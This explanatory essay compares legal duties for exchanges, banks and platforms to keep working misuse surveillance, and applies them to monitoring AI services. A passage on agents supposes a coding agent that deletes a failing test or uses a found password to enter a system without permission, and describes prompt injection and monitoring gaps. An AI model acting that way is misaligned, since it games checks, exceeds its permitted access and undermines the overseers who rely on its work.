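# Surveillance capacity as a condition for operating in a regulated market, and what it implies for AI

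## Which businesses must police their users, and who deploys AI

Some businesses are legally allowed to operate only while they maintain a working system for detecting and acting on misconduct by their users. The main examples are stock and futures exchanges, banks and large online platforms. Such a legal duty is a capacity requirement, which a business breaches by lacking the system, even if no harm follows. The operator is the business that carries the duty, whether it runs a market, a bank, a website or an AI service. Companies that offer AI systems also monitor their users for misuse. The experience of the older industries is relevant to whether the law should impose a capacity requirement on AI companies too, and to how outsiders would know that their monitoring works.

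### Exchanges and manipulated trades

In June 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of US securities markets, filed and settled charges alleging that Mingran Wang, a day trader in California, made more than $1.3 million between 2021 and 2024 by faking demand for shares. According to the SEC (2026), Wang placed buy or sell orders that he never meant to carry out, which moved the price of a security. He then traded for real at the new price and cancelled the false orders, usually before anyone could fill them. Traders call this spoofing. Wang picked more than 150 thinly traded securities and placed the false orders through one brokerage firm and the real trades through another, so neither firm's own records showed the whole pattern.

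Self-regulatory organisations are the first line of defence against such schemes in the United States. These private bodies write rules for their members, watch their trading and punish breaches, under the supervision of a government agency. U.S. Congress' *Securities Acts Amendments of 1975* (1975) defines the term to cover registered stock exchanges, registered associations of securities dealers, and the clearing agencies that settle trades. The dealers' association is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Its head of complex investigations, Smith (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in *Statement of Bryan Smith* that FINRA oversees about 3,300 firms and scans billions of market events a day for manipulation. The SEC inspects FINRA several times a year.

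FINRA also expects the brokerage firms it oversees to run their own surveillance. *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a summary of FINRA's latest findings by the law firm Sidley, reports that some firms' systems could not detect spoofing, wash trades (one trader taking both sides of a deal to simulate activity), prearranged trades, or "marking the close" (placing late orders to shift the day's final price).

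The SEC's *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation* recounts that exchanges policed themselves long before any federal statute required it. New York brokers formed the city's first organised stock market in 1792, and the New York Stock Exchange adopted a constitution in 1817. The purely private arrangement ended after the crash of 1929 and the Pecora hearings, a Senate inquiry that exposed the exchange's failure to investigate manipulation. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required every existing exchange to register with the SEC and act as a self-regulatory organisation, and a 1938 law extended the model to dealers who traded outside the exchanges. Congress decided against giving the whole job to civil servants because it judged that this would cost too much and that people close to the trading understood it better.

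Congress knew this model was flawed, because an exchange earns its money from the traders it is supposed to discipline. An SEC study of 1961–1963 concluded that self-regulatory organisations naturally tend to protect their members, and that their policing weakens when the SEC is not vigilant. In 1975 Congress kept the model but tightened it. Exchanges now had to submit rule changes to the SEC, and to register, they were expressly required to have the capacity to enforce the law against their own members. The SEC also gained the power to initiate rules for exchanges, and exchanges had to seat outsiders on their boards, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*. Futures exchanges have a similar duty under a separate regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

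The duty to police users depends on a business's legal category, so some businesses that look much like exchanges do not have it. Since 1998 the SEC has allowed "alternative trading systems", electronic venues that match buyers and sellers as exchanges do, to register as brokers instead. *Current Regulatory Model for Trading Venues and for Market Data Dissemination* (2015), by SEC staff, explains that such a venue does not have to police its market or discipline its subscribers. It must still join a self-regulatory organisation such as FINRA. In the first half of 2015, 44 of these venues handled almost 15% of trading volume in listed shares.

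Because trading is spread over so many places, no single exchange can see all of a scheme like Wang's. US exchanges have responded partly by pooling surveillance. Under a plan filed with the SEC, they assign FINRA to watch its members for insider trading in listed shares, whichever exchange the trade happens on. In May, the SEC (2026) approved an amended version of the plan, whose parties include the new Texas Stock Exchange. The exchanges and FINRA also built a shared database, the consolidated audit trail, to track each order across all markets from placement to execution or cancellation. In November 2026, the SEC proposed to take direct control of the database, as Traders Magazine's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reported.

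### Banks and laundered money

Suppose a restaurant that used to deposit a few thousand dollars a week starts depositing $9,500 in cash every other day and wiring most of it abroad by evening. The bank's software raises an alert, an automated flag that an event or account may involve misconduct and needs review. An employee compares the deposits with what the bank knows about the customer. If the employee finds no innocent explanation, the bank sends the authorities a suspicious activity report.

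A suspicious activity report is a confidential account of who did what, when, and why it looks like crime. US banks file it with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the Treasury, which makes it available to investigators. The bank does not have to prove an offence, and it may not tell the customer that it has filed. Unlike an exchange, which can fine or expel a member under its own rules, a bank mainly passes what it has seen to the state, which decides whether to pursue it. Federal banking supervisors, such as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, examine whether the bank's monitoring and reporting system is adequate.

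The duty grew in stages. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) summarises the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 as requiring banks to keep records of customers' identities and transactions and to report transactions above set amounts. Congress wanted records that investigators could use to trace criminal and untaxed money. The reporting threshold for cash was $10,000 for decades, which is why the restaurant's $9,500 deposits look odd. At first, a bank could comply by filling in forms, without assessing its customers, but that changed over the next three decades. A 1986 law made money laundering a crime in itself and led supervisors to require compliance programmes. A 1992 law let the Treasury demand reports of suspicious transactions, and the present form of report dates from 1996. After the attacks of September 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act extended the programme requirement to much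 of the financial industry, including brokers.

### Platforms and illegal content

A user uploads a photograph to a file-sharing site. The site computes a digital fingerprint of the image and compares it with a list of fingerprints of known child sexual abuse images. If it finds a match, the site blocks the file, usually closes the account, and reports the user. Platforms seldom have a comparable list for other illegal material, such as terrorist propaganda or fraudulent advertising, so they rely on user complaints, human moderators, and software that estimates what a post contains.

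EU and UK law now require platforms to do parts of this work. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022 and fully applicable since February 2024, platforms must give people a way to report illegal content and must act on the reports. The largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission supervises the largest platforms on those risk duties, and national authorities supervise smaller ones. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires services to assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps against it. Those duties took effect in March 2025, and the communications regulator Ofcom oversees them.

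Both laws came out of disappointment with an EU directive of 2000, which protected hosts from liability for what users posted as long as they did not know about it and removed it once they did. This protection let the industry grow, but left each company to decide how closely to check users' posts. The newer laws keep the protection and add duties about the platform's systems. They are less like licensing than the financial rules are, since an exchange must register and a bank must obtain a charter before it opens, whereas a platform can launch without doing either. EU law also forbids governments from imposing a general monitoring obligation, a duty to watch all users' activity.

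The United States requires less. Under federal law, online services must report any child sexual abuse material they detect to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a non-profit clearing house, but they do not have to search for it, as de Mello Barreto points out.

### Who stands behind an AI service

It is fairly clear who operates an exchange or a bank, but an AI service may involve several companies. The model developer trains the model. The AI deployer makes an AI system available to users or runs it for its own purposes. (EU law uses "deployer" more narrowly, for those who use a system under their own authority.) The cloud host owns the computers the model runs on.

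One company can hold all of these roles. Google trains its Gemini models, runs them in its own data centres and offers them to the public. In other cases, the roles are split between companies. A software firm might build an assistant for dental practices on Anthropic's model Claude, which it accesses through Google's cloud. Anthropic is then the developer, Google the host and the software firm an AI deployer. A patient who uses the assistant may not have heard of any of them.

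This split determines what each company can see. The software firm knows its customers but may be unable to recognise a dangerous request. The host may see a single business account with thousands of people behind it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of controls that apply while a model is running, therefore treats the developer, deployer, end user and fine-tuner as separate possible adversaries. A fine-tuner, who trains an existing model further, can remove the developer's built-in safeguards, though controls outside the model, on the host's platform, may survive. A deployer can also misbehave, for instance by lying about which model it is running. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own hardware, there is no company between them and the model to carry a duty to police use.

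### How misuse monitoring runs

Where a company does stand in between, monitoring usually begins with classifiers, programs that score how likely a text is to belong to a category such as weapons development or fraud. They check the user's request, the model's answer, or both. If the score is high, the system can block the answer immediately or raise an alert. Human reviewers look at some of the alerts, often together with the account's earlier activity, because a student might ask one question about toxins but probably wouldn't ask forty in a particular order. The company can then act on the account, and de Mello Barreto lists the possible measures as warnings, restrictions on access, and bans.

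All but the first of these steps depend on records, and AI companies keep them briefly. According to vendor documents Ansari collected in May 2026, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. Some business customers can arrange for the logs to exclude their content, or for OpenAI to retain no data at all. Google's cloud keeps such logs for 90 days as standard, and for 60 days under a separate arrangement for certain powerful models, including some of Anthropic's. US banks generally keep for five years the records that the Bank Secrecy Act requires. Short retention protects users' privacy, but it also prevents anyone from checking a year later what the classifiers missed.

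A user banned by one firm can move to another. In a second spoofing case, which the SEC (2026) settled in August, a brokerage firm allegedly warned a Las Vegas trader, Frank Cerisano, to stop and then closed his account, but he continued through accounts at other firms. De Mello Barreto expects the same problem with AI, because people who misuse it can switch to another company's model after a ban, or divide a project among several models so that no single provider sees enough to be concerned. In securities trading, regulators can use FINRA's cross-market surveillance and the audit trail to counter this problem. De Mello Barreto wants a central reporting system to do some of the same work for AI.

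### Watching the user and watching the agent

So far the suspect has been a person, but AI systems increasingly work as agents, pursuing a task over many steps by running programs, opening files or sending messages. An agent can do damage that its user never asked for. For example, a user might tell a coding agent to make a failing test pass, and the agent might delete the test or use a password it found to enter a system without permission. A classifier that screens the request will not flag it, and banning the customer would make no sense.

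Monitoring the agent therefore means recording and judging its actions. The tools for this in Ansari's survey include permission rules, which check each action against a written policy before it goes ahead, and sandboxes, which confine the agent's programs to a sealed-off environment. The three vendors Ansari examined most closely (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) all sell both, and two of them offer a switch that suspends a running system. All three also expose some of the model's written reasoning for inspection, which helps only as far as that reasoning reflects what drives the model's behaviour. Ansari's ratings show that such products exist, but don't show whether they would withstand a determined adversary.

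According to Sidley, FINRA has faulted brokers whose surveillance did not cover both their customers' trading and their own. An AI company that monitors only its users has a roughly similar gap, because it would miss its own use of AI.

Some incidents fall under both kinds of monitoring. If a user sets an agent to break into a company's network, both the user's request and the agent's actions are evidence. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document so that an agent reading it will obey them. Ansari classes this as an attack by a user, but the person who wrote the hidden text may have no account with the service, in which case the operator can observe only the agent's behaviour. Much of what AI companies do in-house also involves no outside users to police. A company that runs agents only on its own code is still an AI deployer, but it can monitor only the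 agents and the employees who direct them.

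## Surveillance capacity as a legal condition for operating

A company may monitor its users by choice or because a law pushes it to. One of several ways a law can do this is through a capacity requirement, under which an operator must have a system that can detect and act on misconduct by its users. The operator must keep that system working for as long as it does business, even if no user misbehaves.

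Some capacity requirements are entry conditions, so a business may not open until a regulator accepts its system. Others are continuing duties that apply while the business operates, and the rules for exchanges include both kinds.

### Duties that look similar

A legislature could make a trading venue compensate traders who lose money because of spoofing on the venue. Such liability for harm takes effect only when a victim notices the loss, traces it to the spoofing and sues. The prospect of paying compensation might lead the venue to build surveillance anyway, but a venue without surveillance owes nothing if no victim sues.

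The legislature could instead ban spoofing, as US law does, but the ban binds traders and doesn't require the venue to monitor them. Or the legislature could require the venue to publish a description of its surveillance, which the venue could do by stating that it has none.

A duty to report any misconduct a business finds is easier to mistake for a capacity requirement, because many businesses under such a duty run large detection systems. The main US example is section 2258A of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers*. It requires online services to report child sexual abuse material "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of it, but does not require them to search for it. A service does not have actual knowledge merely because a more careful company would have noticed the images. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises federal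 statutes, a service that knowingly refuses to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 for a first offence if it has at least 100 million monthly users, and up to $600,000 if it is smaller. For repeat offences, the maximums are $1 million and $850,000 respectively.

This arrangement can reward a company for not looking for illegal material. Suppose two file-sharing sites each hold 1,000 illegal images. One scans its files and finds 900. It must report them and store the reported material securely for a year, and it faces fines if its managers knowingly withhold a report. The other site does not scan, receives five complaints from users and reports five images. Both have obeyed the law, but the site that scanned has far more work and legal risk, and its published figures make it look worse.

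Many large companies scan anyway, for the sake of their users, advertisers and reputation. But because scanning is voluntary, the number of reports varies widely. In 2023 Apple made 267 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, while Google made about 1.5 million. The two companies offer different services, so the gap does not measure effort exactly, but section 2258A does not require Apple to narrow it. Congress had constitutional reasons to leave searching voluntary. A capacity requirement would remove the incentive not to search, because a company that did not search would be in breach.

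### Stock exchanges

The clearest entry condition is in section 6(b)(1) of the Securities Exchange Act. The SEC may register an exchange only after finding that it is organized and "has the capacity" to serve the Act's aims, obey the Act, and "enforce compliance by its members".

"So organized" refers to the exchange's structure, such as its rules, its board and its procedure for disciplining members. "Capacity" refers to whether the exchange could do the job, so a good rulebook with nobody to apply it would not be enough. The duty to "enforce compliance by its members" is separate from the exchange's own ordinary duty to obey the law. The SEC must find that an exchange meets these requirements before registering it, so it cannot register an applicant whose ability is in doubt.

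An exchange's rules must be designed to prevent fraud and manipulation, and must provide for penalties including fines, suspension and expulsion. The SEC can order part of an exchange's enforcement work moved to another self-regulatory organisation, which is how FINRA can watch for insider trading on behalf of several exchanges.

Section 5 of the Act forbids exchanges from handling trades without registration and forbids brokers from using an unregistered exchange, so an exchange that skipped registration would also lose its customers. The SEC can exempt an exchange whose trading volume is so limited that registration would be impractical and unnecessary.

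Other parts of the Act require the exchange to keep enforcing the rules after it registers. Section 6(b)(1) does not set how many staff an exchange needs, what software it must use or what share of manipulation it must catch. The SEC has to judge these matters when it reviews an application and when it inspects the exchange.

### Futures exchanges

The law on futures exchanges is more explicit. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) must designate an exchange as a "contract market" before it can open. The U.S. Code's *Designation of boards of trade as contract markets* lists 23 core principles that an exchange must meet "to be designated, and maintain a designation", so each is both an entry condition and a continuing duty.

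Three of the principles matter most here. Core Principle 2 requires an exchange to have the "capacity to detect, investigate, and apply appropriate sanctions to any person" who breaks its rules. Core Principle 3 lets an exchange list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Core Principle 4 makes the exchange responsible for preventing manipulation and price distortion, and requires it to have methods for monitoring trading in real time and reconstructing trades accurately. Exchanges have reasonable discretion over how they comply, unless the CFTC narrows it by rule.

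CFTC regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Compliance With Rules*, require an exchange to have an automated surveillance system that loads each day's orders and trades within 24 hours of the close. The system must be able to flag suspicious patterns, compute traders' gains and losses, and replay the market's events in order. The exchange must also monitor live trading for disorder. It must have enough compliance staff for this work and review their number and workload every year, taking account of rising volume and new products. Staff should normally finish an investigation within 12 months, and must write a report even when they find no violation.

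An exchange may hire another regulated body to do the surveillance, but it remains responsible for the result and must keep enough staff of its own to supervise the contractor. Only the exchange can decide to charge a trader with a violation or to deny a trader access as punishment.

The regulations are specific about equipment, people and deadlines, which an inspector can check, but much vaguer about results. The surveillance system must be "capable of detecting" violations, yet the CFTC sets no minimum recall (the share of misconduct a system flags, out of all the misconduct it examines).

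### Banks

The Bank Secrecy Act requires a bank to maintain a programme against money laundering with at least internal policies and controls, a designated compliance officer, continuing staff training, and an independent audit of the programme. Treasury rules added customer due diligence in 2018. Banks must understand what each customer's account is for, monitor transactions for anything that does not fit, and identify the people who own or control business customers. In 2026, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network proposed revising the programme rules.

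A bank can be in breach even if it has not laundered any money. A separate banking statute requires supervisors to issue a cease-and-desist order, a binding instruction to correct the fault, against any bank that fails to establish and maintain the required procedures or ignores a problem that supervisors have already reported to it.

The programme is formally a continuing duty, but in practice it is also an entry condition. A new bank needs a charter, and the chartering authority reviews the applicant's plans for complying with the Act before letting the bank open.

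### Platforms

Neither the EU's Digital Services Act nor the UK's Online Safety Act sets a condition that a service must meet before entering the market. Under the UK law, a new service has three months from when the law first applies to it to complete its first assessment of the risk from illegal content.

The UK's continuing duty is nevertheless close to a capacity requirement. Services must use proportionate systems and processes to minimise how long the most serious illegal content stays up, and to take illegal content down quickly once they know of it. Ofcom can act against a service for having inadequate systems, without proving that a particular post harmed someone.

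The EU law is a weaker match. The largest platforms must reduce the serious risks they identify, but better content moderation is only one of the possible measures the law lists, alongside changes to design, recommendation algorithms and advertising. A platform might therefore reduce some risks without detecting more misconduct. It must also have a compliance department independent of its business operations. The ban on general monitoring obligations limits how far governments can turn these requirements into a duty to examine everything.

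California has recently imposed an operating condition on companion chatbots, though it concerns users' safety more than their misconduct.

### What happens when capacity fails

The sanctions differ mainly in whether a regulator can keep the business from opening.

| Operator | Before opening | While operating | Possible consequences of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stock exchange | SEC must find that it has the capacity | Must enforce the rules against members | Refusal, fines, limits on activities, loss of registration |
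| US futures exchange | CFTC must designate it under the core principles | Must keep meeting the core principles | Refusal, fines, suspension or loss of designation |
| US bank | Authorities review its plans with the charter application | Must maintain the programme | Refusal, compulsory corrections, fines, growth limits, loss of charter |
| Largest platforms in the EU | No condition | Must assess and reduce risks | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, temporary blocking as a last resort |
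| UK online service | No condition | Must run proportionate systems | Fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and court orders restricting access |
| US online service under section 2258A | No condition | Must report what it knows of | Fines for knowingly failing to report |

Regulators have used most of these powers. In 2013 the SEC fined the Chicago Board Options Exchange $6 million, the first time it had fined an exchange for failures of regulatory oversight. The exchange's staff had not properly understood the short-selling rule they were supposed to enforce.

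Growth limits may hurt a bank more than fines. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States to charges that included failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, and agreed to pay about $3 billion. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency also capped the combined assets of its two US banking subsidiaries at $434 billion. A large bank can absorb a fine, but a cap limits its future profits until the supervisor accepts that it has fixed the programme.

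Regulators rarely withdraw a licence, and they seem readier to do so with small firms. In 2018 the European Central Bank withdrew the licence of Versobank, a small Estonian bank, for serious and lasting breaches of the money-laundering rules. Closing a bank the size of TD would hurt millions of innocent customers, so the threat is less believable for the operators that handle the most activity.

### Prediction markets in 2026

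Prediction markets are a new and fast-growing business that faces a surveillance capacity requirement. Their users trade event contracts, which pay out if a stated event happens, such as a candidate winning an election. JD Supra's *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* explains that prediction markets that accept US customers must register with the CFTC as contract markets. In a March 2026 advisory, CFTC staff described them as front-line regulators of their own trading. States including Nevada and Arizona dispute the CFTC's claim to exclusive authority, according to Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Issues Notable Prediction Markets Advisory and Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*. Where federal law applies, however, prediction markets must meet the same core principles as other contract markets.

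Those principles fit some event contracts badly. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a trader who misuses confidential information from one who can influence the event itself. George Santos, a former congressman and an example of the second kind, traded a contract on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address while posting misleading statements about his attendance to move the price. In July he settled the CFTC's first case of alleged manipulation in a prediction market. He gave up $17,569.98 in profits, paid a $17,500 penalty and accepted a three-year trading ban (Randall, 2026, *CFTC warns prediction market exchanges on 'mention markets'*).

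The Santos case enforced a ban on conduct by penalizing the trader. In September the CFTC's staff turned to the exchanges, with an advisory on "mention markets", which are contracts on whether a named person will say certain words, attend an event or physically interact with someone. The staff now presume that these contracts are easy to manipulate, and an exchange that wants to list one has to show otherwise. Normally an exchange can certify for itself that a new contract complies and list it as early as the next business day.

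Staff will consider whether professional or legal obligations deter the named person from cheating, whether outsiders could pressure that person, and whether the public can verify what happened. They will also consider whether the exchange has surveillance and position limits designed for that contract, including checks of public records to identify likely insiders. Randall notes that the advisory creates no new legal obligations, but it considers capacity for each contract, which is more specific than usual. An exchange with good general surveillance may still have to leave out a product it cannot police, for instance because a podcast host's assistant has seen the script and the assistant's trades look like anyone else's.

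Exchanges cannot look for insiders without knowing who their traders are. On 23 November the CFTC announced a final rule that creates an alternative reporting framework for certain fully collateralised event contracts, in which traders put up their whole possible loss in advance (Crowdfund Insider, *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts*, 2026). The rule moves event contract reporting into the futures regime from 29 January 2027 and requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026).

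The CFTC also has tools that do not depend on surveillance. On 4 December it approved changes to Regulation 40.11, which covers contracts on subjects such as war, terrorism and assassination (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). The objection to these contracts is to the bet itself, and it applies however well the exchange monitors them.

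Core Principle 2 requires an exchange to be able to enforce its own rules, even those stricter than the law. Levin and colleagues point out that federal commodities law forbids trading on secret information only when it is deceptive or breaches a duty, and that some prediction markets have adopted broader bans. The enforcement requirement could discourage strict rules, although exchanges also want traders to believe that trading is fair, and the other core principles set a minimum.

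### Why the law enlists the operator

The CFTC has designated 12 new contract markets since January 2025, while a former director of its enforcement division put the division's staff at under 100, according to Randall. A regulator of that size cannot watch every trade, but it can enlist private businesses to help. Legal scholars call these businesses gatekeepers because they can stop misconduct by refusing to cooperate with wrongdoers.

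Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold someone liable for misconduct that they did not commit but might have prevented. He argued that holding such a gatekeeper liable makes sense if ordinary penalties fail to deter the wrongdoers and the gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to intervene. The gatekeeper must also be able to stop the misconduct reliably, even though wrongdoers will look for a more lenient one, and the law must be able to make it detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

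Exchanges meet these conditions fairly well. Spoofers are hard to catch from outside, and an exchange that earns fees on every trade has a financial reason not to expel a busy trader. The exchange already holds the order data, so reviewing it costs the exchange less than it would cost anyone else. A manipulator cannot easily find a US exchange without surveillance, because an exchange is not allowed to open without it. AI deployers also hold the relevant records, but they would find it harder to prevent misuse reliably, since a user whom one company turns away may be able to run a downloaded model with no gatekeeper.

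Kraakman's theory is about liability, and it explains whom to enlist better than it explains why the duty should be one of capacity.

A capacity requirement helps address two weaknesses of liability. First, misconduct that an operator misses usually stays hidden, so liability applies only to the failures that are discovered. Second, an operator that had to pay for every miss might protect itself by turning away whole groups of customers who merely look risky. Under a capacity requirement, a regulator can find a weak system before it fails, and an honest operator can defend itself by showing that its system was good. The drawbacks are that every operator has to pay for surveillance, including small ones with well-behaved users, and that some will build systems more to please inspectors than to catch misconduct.

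### Two hard cases

An exchange with no surveillance would be in breach under the definition even if it went a whole year without manipulation. The same is true under US law, since neither the SEC nor the CFTC could properly have let it open. Without surveillance, neither the exchange nor its regulator could know that there had been no manipulation, and next year's traders may be less honest. The rule can still seem harsh because the exchange has hurt nobody, especially if the exchange is tiny and surveillance might cost more than any manipulation could. The SEC's power to exempt exchanges with limited volume partly answers this objection, though a clean record alone would not qualify an exchange for the exemption.

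A bank with well-designed monitoring, competent staff and a good audit record is not in breach merely because a terrorist group moves money through it for an attack. The staff of the 9/11 Commission reached a similar view of the banks the hijackers had used, because the hijackers' transactions looked ordinary and gave the banks little reason for suspicion. Victims might still sue under other laws, and supervisors would be right to re-examine the bank's systems, since failing to detect something so serious is evidence that they may be flawed.

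However, if the bank's software had raised an alert about the transfers and nobody had read it for six months because the review team was too small, the bank would have been in breach because its system did not work in practice. This would be true even if the money had been spent lawfully.

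## Detection: what share of misconduct monitoring catches

How much misconduct a monitoring system catches depends on its coverage, the share of activity it examines at all, and its recall, the share it flags of the misconduct it examines. Multiplying the two gives the share of all misconduct that the system catches:

share caught = coverage × recall

A bank that examines half of its transactions and flags 80% of the money laundering in that half catches 40% of all the laundering. This assumes that laundering is equally common in the other half. If launderers learn which half the bank ignores, they will move there, and the bank will catch much less than 40%.

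Low coverage and low recall have different causes. Coverage is low when data never reaches the system, perhaps because an engineer set up a feed wrongly or a manager decided that a type of payment was too expensive to monitor. Recall is low when the system receives the data but does not flag the misconduct, because its rules are out of date, its thresholds are too high, or the offender knows what triggers an alert. Better detection software can raise recall, but it cannot flag transactions it never receives. Low coverage is also easier to overlook, since unexamined activity generates no alerts.

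### TD Bank's unmonitored payments

The TD Bank case, which ended in the guilty plea and the asset cap of 2024, was largely a failure of coverage. According to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank accepted as part of its plea, its automated system did not monitor 92% of its transactions by number, or 74% by value, between January 2018 and April 2024. These amounted to 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion. The percentages don't measure the share of laundering that went unmonitored, because many of the unmonitored transactions were low-risk.

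TD's monitoring system left out all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house (ACH), which US banks use for payroll and bill payments. It also left out most cheques and all transfers between accounts at TD. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) fined the bank separately. According to its *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), TD installed the system in 2008 with some of the vendor's ready-made scenarios (rules that describe suspicious patterns) and did not consider whether they suited its own products. The system could not monitor 98% of domestic ACH transfers because it lacked the necessary transaction codes.

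TD never systematically reviewed the decision to exclude these payments. In 2012 its staff raised the risk rating of ACH transfers to "medium", largely because nobody was monitoring them, and proposed new monitoring scenarios. An executive rejected the proposal, and another employee tried again without success in 2019 and 2020. Senior managers expected every department to keep the same budget from year to year, which they called a "flat cost paradigm". The bank spent less on its US anti-money-laundering work in the 2021 financial year than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%.

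Even a payment type that the system examined could be almost unmonitored. In 2017 TD began offering Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals by phone, and for almost three years it screened none of these payments. In August 2020 it added Zelle to two scenarios written for wire transfers. These scenarios raised an alert when a personal account took in more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But the limit on personal Zelle activity was $10,000 over any 30 days, so a Zelle user could hardly ever set off either scenario. Recall for Zelle payments was therefore close to zero, even though coverage had gone up. The bank told the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) that it was monitoring Zelle.

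Criminals used some banks more than others. Da Ying Sze, who with his associates moved about $474 million through TD, told investigators that he had tried many institutions and used TD most because its procedures were by far the most permissive. He mainly deposited cash. In 2011 TD had switched off several monitoring scenarios for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to recalibrate them, and it did not switch them back on until late 2022. An investment fraud that ran through the bank from 2018 to 2023 also benefited from gaps in its monitoring. FinCEN counted more than 3,000 suspicious transactions worth over $300 million in that case, and nearly half of them were cheques or cheque deposits, which TD was not properly monitoring.

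### JPMorgan's missing orders

JPMorgan's surveillance gaps seem to have been unintentional. In June 2021, while connecting a new exchange to its surveillance, the bank discovered that it had not been receiving data from other venues. The gaps affected at least 30 trading venues worldwide, and some dated back to 2014. In the worst case, described in the CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)* (2024), JPMorgan failed to examine billions of order messages, more than 99% of the total, on one US futures exchange from 2014 to 2021. Most of them came from three algorithmic trading firms that accessed the exchange through the bank.

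The bank had not configured some of its data feeds to deliver complete records. A quarterly check compared the data in certain surveillance systems with the original records, but it exempted feeds that came directly from an exchange, which staff regarded as a "golden source" whose data needed no testing. The exchange's data may well have been perfect, but much of it never reached the surveillance system.

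In 2020, a year before the discovery, JPMorgan settled charges of spoofing in metals and Treasury futures. As part of that settlement, it told the CFTC that its systems watched trades on more than 40 futures and options exchanges. The bank says it did not yet know about the gaps. The number of connected exchanges is a poor measure of coverage, because a firm can be connected to an exchange and still examine almost none of its orders.

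Three US regulators penalised the bank. The OCC (2024) fined it $250 million and required it to get the agency's clearance before adding trading venues. The Federal Reserve (2024) fined it about $98.2 million, and the CFTC fined it $200 million, half of which the bank could offset against the other two fines. The CFTC based its case only on the bank's failure to supervise and did not have to prove that any trader had cheated.

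The missed data may have contained little misconduct. Banking Dive reports that JPMorgan had nearly finished reviewing it by February 2024 and had identified no employee misconduct and no harm to clients or the market. But the bank conducted that review itself, and spoofing is hard to prove from order data alone. The OCC ended its order in March 2026 without giving a reason, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Released From OCC Order Over Trading Surveillance Gaps* (2026).

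### What limits coverage of AI use

AI companies can make both of these mistakes, and they also face technical limits that banks do not. A bank must record every payment to know who owns what, whereas an AI company can answer a question and then delete the exchange.

A classifier can score a conversation as it happens, even if the conversation is later deleted. If a customer has arranged for OpenAI to retain no data, for example, real-time monitoring could cover the whole account, while any later review, such as a search for patterns that develop over several weeks, would cover none of it. An operator that reports a single coverage figure should therefore say whether it refers to real-time monitoring or later review.

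Cloud hosts add a second set of records, with their own settings. Ansari found that Google's cloud can log full requests and responses for other companies' models only if the customer connects through a regional endpoint (an address tied to one location), not a global or multi-regional one. The logs go into a database table that the customer owns, so a developer whose model runs on the host's computers cannot assume it will see the text. Google also runs its own abuse monitoring, so the host and the developer could each assume that the other is watching a particular kind of traffic, which is similar to the assumption JPMorgan made about its exchanges.

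Ordinary encryption protects a conversation on its way to the company, which decrypts it to run the model and can examine it then. Confidential computing is a bigger obstacle to monitoring because it runs the model inside an enclave, a sealed part of the hardware that even the computer's owner cannot read. Google rents out such machines, and Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips support the technique. However, Ansari found no major provider in vendor documents from May 2026 that offered it through its standard interface for using models. A customer can still rent a confidential machine and install a model on it. The host can then see how long the machine runs but not what anyone asks the model.

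An operator can still monitor a model running in an enclave by putting the misuse classifier inside with it and letting out only the alerts. The enclave can also produce cryptographic evidence of the code it is running, which might let an outsider confirm, without seeing anyone's conversations, that the classifier was switched on. That evidence would not show how well the classifier detects misuse.

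Companies usually don't monitor models that run on the user's own phone or laptop, whether people choose them for convenience or to avoid monitoring. A manufacturer could build a classifier into its own app, but a determined user could remove it or install a different model. Nobody knows how many conversations take place on these models, so coverage can be calculated for one company's service but not for AI use as a whole.

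The calculation could be fairly easy for a company's own service. Ansari reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all meter each request for billing. An auditor could compare the number of requests a company billed with the number its classifier scored, and ask about any difference, without needing to read conversations. This is essentially the check that JPMorgan did not run on its exchange feeds. It would miss only requests that the company does not meter, which might include some of its own internal use.

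### Accuracy when misconduct is rare

Suppose people hold 10 million conversations a day with an AI service, and 1 in 100,000 is seriously harmful, such as one in which the user gets help with a weapon. That makes 100 harmful conversations a day. The company's classifier examines 80% of all conversations, so if the harmful ones are spread evenly, it examines 80 of them. With 90% recall, it flags 72 of those 80. Of the 28 harmful conversations it misses, it examined 8 and did not examine the other 20.

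The classifier also flags some harmless conversations. Suppose its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless conversations it flags, is only 0.1%. With almost 8 million harmless conversations to examine, it would raise about 8,000 false alerts. Its precision, the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, would be 72 out of 8,072, or about 0.9%. A reviewer would have to read about 112 flagged conversations to find a harmful one. Reviewing a day's alerts at five minutes each would take 84 people an eight-hour shift.

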